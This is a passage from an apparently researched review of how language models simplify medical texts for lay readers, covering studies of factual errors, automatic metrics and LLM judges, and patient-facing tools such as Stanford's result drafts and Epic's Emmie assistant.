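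These results don't show that retrieval made the summaries less true. Rosati points out that the factuality scores compare a summary only with the original article, so a correct definition can count as an error. Retrieval may also introduce errors if the model uses a passage that is irrelevant or wrong. A fair test would check the explanations against medical knowledge and the reported findings against the article. The ReLay study did roughly this, and personalisation still lowered support for both.

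### Selecting the content first

*NapSS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) split simplification into two stages. First, a classifier trained on the overlap between abstracts and human-written reference summaries selected the sentences that mattered most for a plain summary. A fine-tuned BART then simplified those sentences, with key phrases from every sentence of the abstract added to its input to keep the order of the argument. NapSS is now mainly of historical interest, but newer pipelines still divide the work similarly.

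Lu and colleagues compared NapSS with their own version of Devaraj and colleagues' penalised model on 100 abstracts. Computer science researchers rated each output from 0 to 2. NapSS scored higher for factuality (1.66 compared with 1.17) but lower for simplicity (1.12 compared with 1.43). Two experts with a medical background also rated NapSS higher for factuality (1.28 compared with 0.99), but they rated only the cases on which the other raters had disagreed most.

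Flores and colleagues found the opposite order. Their GPT judge marked 21 of 50 NapSS summaries as inconsistent, compared with 15 of 50 from the penalised model. That gap could easily be due to chance. Each team also trained its own copies of the models. Lu and colleagues' copy of the penalised model produced much simpler text than the original (grade 9.3 versus 12.0), so it may also have made more errors.

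Selecting the right sentences can't prevent errors that a model makes while rewriting them. Lu and colleagues print one example in full, from a review of hormone treatment for prostate cancer. The reviewers wrote that intermittent and continuous treatment were equally effective "for potency", meaning sexual function. In NapSS's version, intermittent treatment was as effective as continuous treatment "in reducing the risk of adverse events". Lu and colleagues criticise NapSS for leaving out a finding about impotence but don't mention this change of outcome. The penalised model made a similar error, changing "Few events were reported" to "Few side effects were reported", which sounds reassuring, unlike the original.

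### Asking a model to correct its text

People who prompt a model can't change its training, but they can change their instructions or ask for a revision. A general instruction to be accurate doesn't reliably help, and it made broad claims more common in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. In *Two-Pronged Human Evaluation of ChatGPT Self-Correction in Radiology Report Simplification*, Yang, Cherian and Vucetic (2024) tested a procedure that gives the model specific criticism.

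One system used four copies of ChatGPT-3.5 with different instructions. The first wrote a plain version of a radiology sentence. Two others commented on it in the roles of a radiologist and a patient. The fourth summarised their comments and sent them back to the first, and the cycle repeated until the fourth found nothing important left to fix.

Yang and colleagues applied this to 40 sentences from real reports, starting from either a plain prompt or one that asked the model to reason step by step. A human radiologist rated the results from 1 to 5. Eight students without medical training guessed how serious each finding was, and the team compared their answers with the radiologist's.

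| Version | Correctness | Completeness | Simplicity | Severity guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.73 | 4.90 | 3.10 | 38.8% |
| Plain prompt, revised | 4.65 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 38.8% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 4.50 | 4.78 | 4.38 | 42.0% |
| Step-by-step prompt, revised | 4.63 | 4.88 | 4.58 | 52.3% |

Revision made the text simpler with both prompts. Its effect on correctness depended on the prompt, but the differences were tiny. With the plain prompt, correctness fell by a total of three rating points across all 40 sentences.

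The radiologist found eight factual errors in the 80 revised sentences. One original described spots on a scan as "probably simple cysts", but the revised version said there were cysts. Another revised sentence stated that a patient's shrunken kidneys were "not functioning well", which a CT scan can't show. A third described someone as recovering from a hysterectomy, although the report recorded only that the operation had happened at some point.

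Yang and colleagues observed that the model sometimes invented information while responding to the comments, so revision can introduce errors. But the printed examples show only the final versions, so the word "probably" could already have been missing from the first draft. One of the radiologist's judgements is also open to question. They rejected "clusters of immune cells" as a description of granulomas, which do consist largely of immune cells, at least before they calcify. Because only one radiologist judged the texts, we cannot tell how many of the eight errors another would have marked.

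Revising the output of the plain prompt made students more confident about how serious a finding was, but no more likely to choose the right level. Their wrong guesses were closer to it, however. They did better with the revised step-by-step versions, probably because these often stated the severity outright. One called a slipped bone in the spine "mild", a word that was not in the original sentence. Readers praised statements of severity in several comments, but a doctor needs to check any judgement the model has added.

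### Pipelines with many steps

Newer systems give each part of the job to a separate prompt. *A Multi-Agent Framework with Diagnostic Feedback for Iterative Plain Language Summary Generation* (Arias Russi, Salazar Lara and Manrique, 2025) describes one with 14 components for Cochrane summaries. Some components extract the background, methods, results and limitations from the abstract, and others assemble and edit the draft. An evaluator compares the draft with the extracted facts and with typical features of human-written summaries, such as sentence length. One version also used a glossary of 20,637 medical terms.

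The team compared the pipeline with a single detailed prompt based on the same Cochrane guidance on 100 recent abstracts. The table gives AlignScore against the abstract, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade. The GPT-5 figures come from the version with the glossary, and the others from a version that repeated the evaluation up to ten times.

| Model | AlignScore: one prompt | AlignScore: pipeline | Grade: one prompt | Grade: pipeline |
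|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.782 | 0.799 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.769 | 0.789 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.740 | 0.800 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.754 | 0.782 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, checked by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.764 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.850 | 0.840 | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The pipeline usually brought the text slightly closer to the abstract but made it harder to read. The most promising result came when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the text and Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated it, which improved both measures compared with Llama's single prompt. This was only one combination, and Arias Russi and colleagues did not test any of the differences for statistical significance.

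The scores are a poor guide to quality. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest AlignScore, and the human-written summaries scored only 0.755, lower than most of the models did. Human writers draw on the full review and add explanations, and both lower the score. No person checked whether the pipeline's summaries had kept the comparators, outcomes and degrees of certainty.

The version with the glossary also used more computation. It processed about 100,000 tokens per summary, while the baseline called the model once. Arias Russi and colleagues call their results inconclusive, and a good single prompt looks like the sensible starting point.

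For PLABA, Chang and colleagues used a mixture of agents, in which seven models each wrote a version and Gemini 1.5 Flash combined them. The combined text had an AlignScore of about 54, well below the 72 to 86 that three of the seven models achieved alone with similar prompts. Human judges in the 2024 competition rated the mixture more favorably, giving it 89.5 for accuracy, and 93.1 when it included fine-tuned models. An entry listed only as "GPT" matched the higher accuracy score and scored higher for simplicity, so combining models brought no clear advantage.

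### Differences between models

Choosing a better model may matter more than elaborate prompting, but recent comparisons rarely test directly whether simplified text keeps the original meaning. *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared Mistral-Small 3 24B with Qwen2.5 32B on biomedical abstracts.

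| Measure | Human versions | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Original vocabulary kept | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Dale-Chall grade | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Length compared with the source | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The evidence doesn't firmly support Githinji and colleagues' conclusions that Mistral preserves content as well as people do and that this is because it was designed to follow instructions. Mistral kept more of the original words than Qwen did, which tends to raise BERTScore even when the claims change. The two models also differ in size, developer and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of design.

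The last two rows of the table are more informative. The human versions were about three grades easier by the Dale-Chall formula, which counts words outside a list of familiar ones. People also made the text 9% longer than the source, while the models shortened it by about 16%. People probably used the extra words for explanations, although the study did not check this.

### How much text the model receives

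A system can rewrite one sentence at a time, as the PLABA rules encourage, but a sentence in an abstract often depends on the ones before it. Lu and colleagues reproduce a Cochrane abstract on assisted birth that reports "no significant differences between the two methods". Without the earlier sentences, there is nothing to identify the two methods, and a model may guess what they are.

Supplying the earlier sentences solves that problem but does not stop models from inventing content. PLABA_1, for example, still made up the rest of a study. Chang and colleagues also kept sentences separate but did not compare this with rewriting whole abstracts. The closest evidence comes from Rust and colleagues' discharge summaries, where working section by section seemed to make the text more complete but tripled its length.

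At the other extreme, a model can read the full article. *Abstracts or full text* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026) compared abstracts with full articles as input, using articles from *eLife* and *PLOS*. An *eLife* abstract averages 217 tokens and the full article about 14,000. The table shows the results for *eLife* after fine-tuning. The overall score averages 11 measures of readability, similarity to the reference and consistency. The next three columns show the consistency measures.

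| Model and input | Overall | SummaC | FENICE | LongDocFACTScore | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abstract | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, full text | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 15.7 |
| MobileLLM-Pro-1B, abstract | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 12.2 |
| MobileLLM-Pro-1B, full text | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 14.9 |

Evgin and colleagues conclude that abstracts work better overall than full texts, and fine-tuning on abstracts was 4.7 times faster. However, consistency makes up only 27% of the overall score. Across the two journals, Qwen scored higher with the full text in all eight comparisons on SummaC and in seven on FENICE, but higher with the abstract in all eight on LongDocFACTScore. Its near-perfect SummaC score of 0.99 was for text at a grade level of almost 16, so the model may have copied more of the source.

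Both models have only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind popular chatbots, and may perform poorly on long articles. Evgin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better on several measures with the full text. The full text of a Cochrane review also contains information that human writers use and the abstract often omits. A model given the full text could include those details without inventing them, an advantage that none of these scores measures.

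## How well automatic checks detect changed meaning

Developers use software to score most simplified text because experts cannot read thousands of outputs. The software may count the words that the simplified text shares with its source, compare the meanings of words, test whether the source supports each statement, or use another language model to judge the text. The better checks can often tell a good system from a bad one, but they are much less reliable for deciding whether a particular summary has changed a claim.

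### Word overlap

ROUGE-L is one of several ROUGE scores that compare a model's text with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose, as an invented case, that the reference is "The drug does not lower the risk of stroke in older adults." One model writes a faithful paraphrase, and another copies the sentence but drops "not":

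- "Taking this medicine does not make older people less likely to have a stroke."
- "The drug does lower the risk of stroke in older adults."

The reference has 12 words and the paraphrase has 14. They share four ("does", "not", "older" and "stroke"), so the paraphrase has a ROUGE-1 score of 100 × 2 × 4 ÷ (12 + 14), or 31. The false sentence has 11 words and shares all of them with the reference, so its score is 100 × 2 × 11 ÷ (12 + 11), or 96.

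| Score | Faithful paraphrase | Near-copy without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 31 | 96 |
| ROUGE-2 | 8 | 86 |
| ROUGE-L | 23 | 96 |

The false sentence scores far higher on all three versions. On ROUGE-1, a missing "not" costs exactly as much as a missing "the".

SARI, a score designed for simplification, also uses the source text. The score is higher when the words and short word sequences that the model kept, deleted and added match the human writers' choices. If the source contained "not" and the human writer kept it, deleting it would lower the score, but only as one wrong deletion among many choices, with no extra weight for reversing the meaning.

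### Similarity of meaning

BERTScore gives credit for paraphrases that ROUGE would miss. A language model turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers, as BART's encoder does. Software then finds the closest match for each word in the other text, where 1 is a perfect match:

precision = average best match for the words of the output

recall = average best match for the words of the reference

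BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose that each word of the false sentence matches the same word in the reference at 0.98, while the best match for "not" is only 0.50. Precision is then 0.98, recall is (11 × 0.98 + 0.50) ÷ 12 = 0.94, and the score is 0.96. These values are invented, but they show how averaging over a sentence can almost hide a change of meaning caused by one word. To score as well, the faithful paraphrase would need nearly perfect matches, although it shares few words with the reference.

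### Entailment and question answering

An entailment model estimates how likely one passage is to support another. AlignScore divides the source into chunks, finds the chunk that best supports each sentence of the summary, and averages the sentence scores. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one false sentence scores 0.05, the summary still gets 0.86, well above the average of 0.68 that Joseph and colleagues found for GPT-4's summaries in FactPICO.

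Another entailment method, DAE, checks each pair of grammatically linked words separately. Joseph and colleagues took the lowest result for each summary, so one unsupported link, or one mistake by the checker, was enough to lower the score.

QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions about the text, use a model to answer them from both the summary and the source, and compare the answers. The questions usually ask for a noun or a name, so the checks can miss other changes. For example, "What did the drug lower the risk of?" might get the answer "stroke" from both a true sentence and a false one.

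A similar method called QAEval draws its questions from the human-written reference and looks for the answers in the model's summary. It therefore tests whether the summary contains what the human writer thought worth saying. If the model invents a side effect, QAEval may miss it because no question covers it.

### Language models as judges

In this field, a judge is a language model instructed to rate a text, usually with the source provided. It can give one overall score or make many small decisions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a judge that checks each fact in a model's conclusion against the Cochrane abstract and plain language summary, which can reveal unsupported additions. It also checks whether each fact in the reviewers' conclusions appears in the model's version, which can reveal omissions.

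*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) lists three biases that earlier research documented in language models used as judges: they prefer longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own writing.

### Agreement with experts on trial summaries

Joseph and colleagues compared automatic scores with the medical students' ratings of FactPICO's 345 summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a check ranks the summaries in the same order as the students and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They had GPT-4 judge the summaries either by reading the whole abstract and summary or by first extracting the population, intervention, comparator, outcome and results and then comparing them.

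| Check | Correlation with average expert rating | Correlation with comparator rating | Pairs in the experts' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.152 | 0.123 | 54.5% |
| AlignScore | 0.244 | 0.140 | 58.9% |
| QAFactEval | 0.289 | 0.176 | 61.1% |
| QuestEval | 0.290 | 0.177 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4, whole text | 0.475 | 0.341 | 67.6% |
| GPT-4, extraction first | 0.474 | 0.387 | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B, whole text | 0.047 | 0.015 | 40.2% |

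GPT-4 was clearly the best judge, but it still ranked about one pair in three differently from the experts. Small models such as Mistral were nearly useless as judges. QAFactEval and QuestEval did worst on the comparator, one of the elements that models most often describe badly. GPT-4 did better on the comparator when it extracted the elements first, presumably because it had to look for a comparison group before giving a score.

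These correlations cover the trial's elements and findings but not the statements that models added. A check could do well in this table and still miss an added statement, such as the one in Llama-2's output that raloxifene prevents weak bones.

The metrics were better at ranking whole systems. QuestEval, QAFactEval and AlignScore all put Alpaca first, GPT-4 second and Llama-2 third, as the students did. This is weak evidence, because three systems can be ranked in only six ways, and Alpaca copied so much of each abstract that almost any measure of closeness to the source would put it first. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites an argument from an earlier benchmark, TRUE, that system-level correlation is the wrong way to test such metrics. The argument surely holds for patients, who need to know whether the one summary they are reading is accurate.

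GPT-4 also gave all three systems higher average marks than the students did, and the gap was largest for its own summaries (3.53 compared with 3.33). Joseph and colleagues saw no sign of bias toward its own writing, and the gap for Llama-2 was nearly as large. But they found that GPT-4 often gave high marks to summaries with factual problems and left critical errors out of some of its written reasons. With extraction first, its marks were lower than the students' for all three systems.

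### Agreement with experts and readers elsewhere

In the PLABA competition, the two metrics designed for simplification, SARI and SAMSA (which analyses sentence structure), correlated worst with expert judgements. BERTScore did much better. According to *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*, this is why the organisers did not pay for new references in 2024. The 2023 scores show that automatic and expert evaluations can differ widely.

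| Entry | SARI | ROUGE-1 | Accuracy, judged by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoschAI_1 | 44.69 | 71.81 | 94.87 |
| PLABA_1 | 35.90 | 53.25 | 94.87 |
| MasonNLP_1 | 39.47 | 60.88 | 92.52 |
| BeeManc_1 | 40.58 | 60.20 | 75.00 |
| PT3M_1 | 34.47 | 46.24 | 12.61 |

BoschAI_1 and PLABA_1 were equally accurate, but their ROUGE-1 scores differ by almost 19 points. PT3M_1 was almost always wrong or incomplete, yet its SARI score is within 1.5 points of PLABA_1's. Each sentence had four human-written versions for comparison, so a shortage of references doesn't explain the mismatch between these scores and accuracy. Experts judged accuracy on only a small sample of the sentences, but sampling can't explain an 82-point gap in accuracy.

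Guo and colleagues tested whether any of ten automatic scores predicted how well lay readers understood a summary. Only QAEval was a statistically significant predictor. A QAEval score one standard deviation higher was associated with a score 3.9 percentage points higher on multiple-choice comprehension questions (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.5). The corresponding differences were −0.1 percentage points for ROUGE, 1.1 for BERTScore and −1.6 for SARI.

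QAEval's lead is narrow, since two measures of how well the sentences fit together had effects of 3.3 and 3.2 points and just missed significance (p = 0.053). Summaries that contain the answers to set questions score higher on both QAEval and the readers' test, so some relationship between the two is unsurprising and doesn't show that QAEval can find a false claim.

### Planted errors

To find out which kinds of error a check misses, which correlations can't show, researchers can plant known errors in a text and see whether the score falls. Guo, August and colleagues (2023) did this in *APPLS* with biomedical abstracts and their plain summaries. They built a test summary from sentences of each abstract, varied the wording by translating it into German and back, and made 11 kinds of change in increasing amounts. Some changes were errors, such as altered numbers, verbs replaced with their opposites,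 swapped medical terms and negated sentences. Others were harmless or helpful, such as synonyms and added definitions.

| Change | Desired response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 to 5 to numbers | Score falls | None of the established metrics detected it |
| Replacing verbs with opposites | Score falls | QAEval distinguished these from synonyms best |
| Replacing verbs with synonyms | Little change | BERTScore reacted somewhat |
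| Adding correct definitions | No fall | ROUGE, BERTScore and QAEval fell |
| Simplifying sentences | Score rises | Only SARI responded consistently |

The failure on numbers is serious in medical text, where changing 2 milligrams to 7 could harm someone. SARI scores changed with simplification but not with the planted errors, so a developer who relied on SARI could make text simpler but less accurate without seeing the score fall. Guo and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, with QAEval for faithfulness. GPT-4, used as a judge, was sensitive to both factual errors and simplification, and it detected swapped medical terms more readily when the prompt listed all the criteria at once.

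None of the 11 changes in APPLS deletes "may", removes the comparison group or widens a result from one group of patients to everyone, although these are some of the most common faults in real summaries. The fluent errors that models make may also be harder to detect than a number changed at random.

More recent tests on general text found similar weaknesses. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), scores from BERTScore and all the word-overlap metrics changed with text length. Metrics that researchers often recommend as more sensitive to content than ROUGE were the least reliable at detecting unrelated sentences.

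### Correct explanations that look like errors

A check that uses only the source will often flag a good explanation. For example, GPT-4 described whiplash as an injury that happens when the head jerks hard, but the trial abstract used the word without defining it. An entailment model finds no support for the definition in the abstract, and a question such as "What causes whiplash?" has no answer there, so both checks lower the score for a true and useful sentence. Comparing with a human reference doesn't solve this, because the human writer may have explained a different term. This lowered the scores for added definitions in APPLS.

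A developer who selects models by a score that penalizes all content absent from the source will tend to choose ones that explain less. Ignoring all such content would be worse, because the check would then miss invented results.

PlainQAFact, designed by You and Guo, first classifies each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation. For an explanation, it also looks up relevant passages in medical reference texts. It then generates questions about the sentence and compares the answers, as other question-answering methods do. You and Guo found that earlier metrics could verify statements based on the source but did poorly on added explanations, and that PlainQAFact did better on their own collection of summaries.

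The method depends on classifying each sentence correctly. The sentence about raloxifene is worded like a definition, so a classifier could easily mistake it for background. Medical references describe raloxifene as a treatment for weak bones, so they might seem to support the sentence, even though the abstract only stated an aim. Any claim about what a treatment does should probably go through both checks.

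Chan and colleagues used the same division for ReLay's personalised summaries. Their GPT-5.2 judge agreed with the majority of medical annotators on 91% of the claims, about as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other (86% to 90%). Because there were only 77 claims, the judge's true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 96%.

### How newer judges compare with medical experts

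Research from 2026 suggests that, on narrow questions, current models are much better judges than GPT-4 was. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators checked a medical assistant's answers against lists of specific requirements and agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 items. *DocScope* tested how well models judge the factual consistency of statements about long documents, mostly outside medicine. Agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7.

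Language models used as judges agree less with human reviewers as the task becomes more open. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting information, 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports, and 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Doctors also disagree with one another about diagnosis and safety, so a model could hardly reach much higher agreement on those tasks.

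Automatic checks can fail for reasons other than disagreement among experts. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two people rated the factual consistency of answers to public health questions, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.46. GPT-OSS-120B, the model used as a judge, had a kappa of only 0.06 with one of them and 0.17 with the other. The researchers dropped its factual consistency scores from their later analysis.

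A language model judge's measured agreement with experts can vary greatly depending on how agreement is defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 0.83 across 13 studies. But one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time agreed with the majority only 51% of the time. Having several experts gives a judge more chances to match at least one of them.

The most worrying results concern deliberately altered text, which is closest to the problem of changed meaning. The same review reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people when validating ordinary medical concepts (kappa 0.78) but poorly when the concepts had been altered (0.24). *Can We Trust the Judges?* describes a 2024 study in which judges missed the planted faults in more than half of cases on average. Those judges are old, but the result for Claude is recent. *Reassessing High-Performing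 LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached a kappa of 0.65 with medical experts, and the disagreements suggested that judges relied more on surface overlap with the reference answer. This reliance is a milder form of the fault that makes ROUGE give a higher score to the sentence without "not".

Running the same judge several times makes its verdict steadier but not necessarily more correct, because it could overlook a missing "may" every time. *CARE* (2026), a system that looks for errors and omissions in medical summaries, runs GPT-5-mini on each sentence five times and averages the answers. Agreement between runs was high (0.71 to 0.90), but the paper warns that this does not measure clinical correctness.

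### What a check needs to screen single summaries

A check used to screen individual summaries must catch most of the texts that contain an error (a high detection rate). It also needs a low false alarm rate, or staff will spend their time rereading good texts and may begin to ignore the warnings. The correlation between a check's scores and people's scores doesn't measure either rate. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German text, automatic judges' scores for preserving meaning correlated well with people's (0.77). Yet the judges gave one cluster of texts total scores between 40 and 100, while people gave the same texts less than 20.

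Agreement can mislead too, because most texts contain no error. Suppose that 7% of 1,000 simplified radiology reports contain an error, close to the pooled rate in Alabed and colleagues' meta-analysis, and that a check catches 90% of the faulty reports but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The check would be right about 900 of the reports, but 93 of its 156 flags would be wrong.

| Result of the check | Reports with an error | Reports without an error |
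|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 93 |
| Passed | 7 | 837 |

The check classifies 900 of the 1,000 reports correctly, or 90%. Software that passed every report would classify 93% correctly but catch no errors. The check is still much more useful, because only 0.8% of the reports it passes contain an error. If it caught half the faulty reports instead of 90%, that share would be 4%, not far below the 7% without any check. In the original example, a human reviewer would have to read 156 flagged reports to find 63 with errors, far less work than reading all 1,000.

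Checking a summary sentence by sentence makes false alarms harder to control. If a check wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 40% of sound ten-sentence summaries (1 − 0.95^10). To keep that to about 10%, it must wrongly flag no more than about 1% of sound sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives an idea of how far some model judges are from this. On general text, Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. These are fairly small models, and the disagreements include missed errors as well as false alarms, but at a rate of 10%, a ten-sentence summary has a 65% chance of at least one disagreement, again assuming independence.

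The acceptable rates of missed errors and false alarms depend on the document. In a discharge letter, missing a change to an instruction to stop a drug is so dangerous that many false alarms would be worth tolerating. For a leaflet about a common condition, the two rates can be more balanced. Developers should measure both rates on real summaries of the same type, separately for each kind of change, because a check that catches 95% of wrong numbers may still miss most omitted comparators.

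## Use in patient-facing services and the rules that apply

Hospitals already use language models to explain results and notes to patients, although automatic checks can't reliably detect whether a simplified text has changed a claim in the original. In some services a clinician reads the text first, while in others it goes straight to the patient.

### Drafts that a clinician approves

US law requires health organisations to release test results as soon as they are ready, so patients often see the technical version before a doctor has commented on it. Stanford Health Care built a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft a plain explanation of the results, which a physician reviews and edits before sending (Armitage, 2025, *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*).

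Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025) surveyed the clinicians in a pilot of this tool for *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*. Of the 244 who had used it at least once, 93 replied. Of those, 72% thought it led to better explanations and 54% considered it ready for broad use. But 13 of the 16 written comments about accuracy were negative, and one clinician complained that the drafts left out some lab results or explained them wrongly. Nobody counted the errors in the drafts, and clinicians who gave up on the tool early may have been less likely to answer the survey.

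Epic, an electronic health record software company, makes a similar tool called Art. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, reports that Art has helped its staff write over 55,000 messages to patients. When clinicians started from a draft from Art, patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about their results. The announcement gives no error rate, and the drop in messages is hard to interpret. Patients may have understood their results better, but a patient who receives a clear but wrong explanation also has no reason to write back. Clinicians may also have used the drafts mostly for simple results.

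### Assistants that answer patients directly

Epic also makes Emmie, an assistant inside its patient portal, MyChart. Emmie immediately answers patients' questions about visit notes, lab results or past messages. According to Sutter Health's *Emmie* page, all Sutter patients can use the assistant to find or summarise information in their charts. Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) announced in August that Community Health Network was adopting it too.

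No clinician approves Emmie's answers. An Epic director explains in TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* that the care team can't see the conversations afterwards, partly because patients may want to ask about embarrassing symptoms in private. The same article names several consumer rivals that technology companies launched in early 2026, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health.

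*Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of Epic's results assistant at UC San Diego Health. In the summer of 2025, 131 patients used it to ask about their own results, then filled in a survey. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and was instructed never to invent results. Patients gave it 81 out of 100 for usability, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again.

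These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. Team members did some initial checks, but nobody logged the answers or systematically reviewed them for errors. Most of the patients had college degrees, and several of the paper's authors worked for Epic. One patient with colon polyps asked how worried to be. Tai-Seale and colleagues comment that the benign tissue result was reassuring but regular monitoring was still needed because of the size of one polyp. A patient who asks only how worried to be could easily miss the need for follow-up, even if every sentence in the answer is true.

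Epic has since expanded its testing. Tai-Seale and colleagues describe thousands of simulated conversations, which an AI grader scores and people audit from time to time. An Epic director told the Miami Herald that the company checks Emmie's output daily. Neither account includes an error rate.

| Service | Who reviews the text first | Can the patient see the source? | Error data |
|---|---|---|---|
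| Stanford's result comments | A physician | Yes, in the portal | Clinicians' comments, but no error rate |
| Memorial Hermann's result comments | A clinician | Yes, in the portal | No rate in the announcement |
| Emmie | Nobody | Yes, in the portal | A description of Epic's tests, but no error rate |
| Consumer chatbots | Nobody | Yes, if the patient supplied it | Outside studies of general health questions |

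Results for similar assistants vary widely. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, the share of conversations that passed on clinical safety ranged from 56% to 99%, depending on the agent. The most common failure was recognising that someone was suicidal but not giving them the number of a crisis line.

### How well reviewers catch errors

Clinicians can catch any kind of error if they compare the draft with the record and have time to do it properly. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures use the same measure, reviewers removed about 88% of the errors. Reviewers will probably miss more of a language model's errors, because these usually read well, whereas speech recognition often produces words that make no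 sense in the sentence.

Omissions may be harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to correct. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that AI judges did little better than chance at detecting omissions in clinical notes. They also cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors, so people may not share this weakness.

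A polished draft can also make a reviewer less careful, an effect known as automation bias. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, even though senior doctors later found more errors in the AI versions. The summaries were for clinicians, but a doctor who approves a plain-language version for a patient does much the same job.

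An experiment on mammograms gives an idea of how strong the effect can be. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would look reliable, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Drafts that are nearly always right would build up the same trust in a hospital, though checking a text against a record is easier than judging an ambiguous image.

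### How long review takes

Clinicians at Stanford estimated that the drafts saved them a median of 1.1 minutes per result, with answers ranging from five minutes saved to more than three minutes lost. Memorial Hermann reports an average saving of nine seconds per comment, which would come to about 138 hours over 55,000 messages. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ, but clinicians may well overestimate the time saved.

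Research on replies to patients' messages has similar findings. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one, physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. In another, reading and writing times did not change, although staff felt less exhausted. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

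*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. The software wrote a draft for every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to read. AI drafts are better suited to comments on test results, because the clinician has already decided to write a comment.

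A hospital adopts the drafts to save time, but a clinician who carefully compares each one with the record may save none. A very short review time is therefore a reason to check how many errors reviewers are catching.

### Source links and fixed wording

Linking each plain sentence to its source lets readers check it. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* suggests that readers could also learn medical terms by comparing the source with a line-by-line version like those in the PLABA competition. Links work well for catching wrong numbers and unsupported additions, which have no matching passage in the source. They are much less useful for catching omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. Readers must also understand the source to check against it, so links probably help clinicians more than patients.

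The source text may also be wrong. Fox and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. At least 31.3% of the 565 notes contained a verified failure. Two of the products recorded a physical examination after a telephone call, when none could have taken place. A model could simplify such a note faithfully and still give the patient false information, even if every link led to a matching sentence in the note. The team also checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations, and all of them differed from the transcript in some way that mattered.

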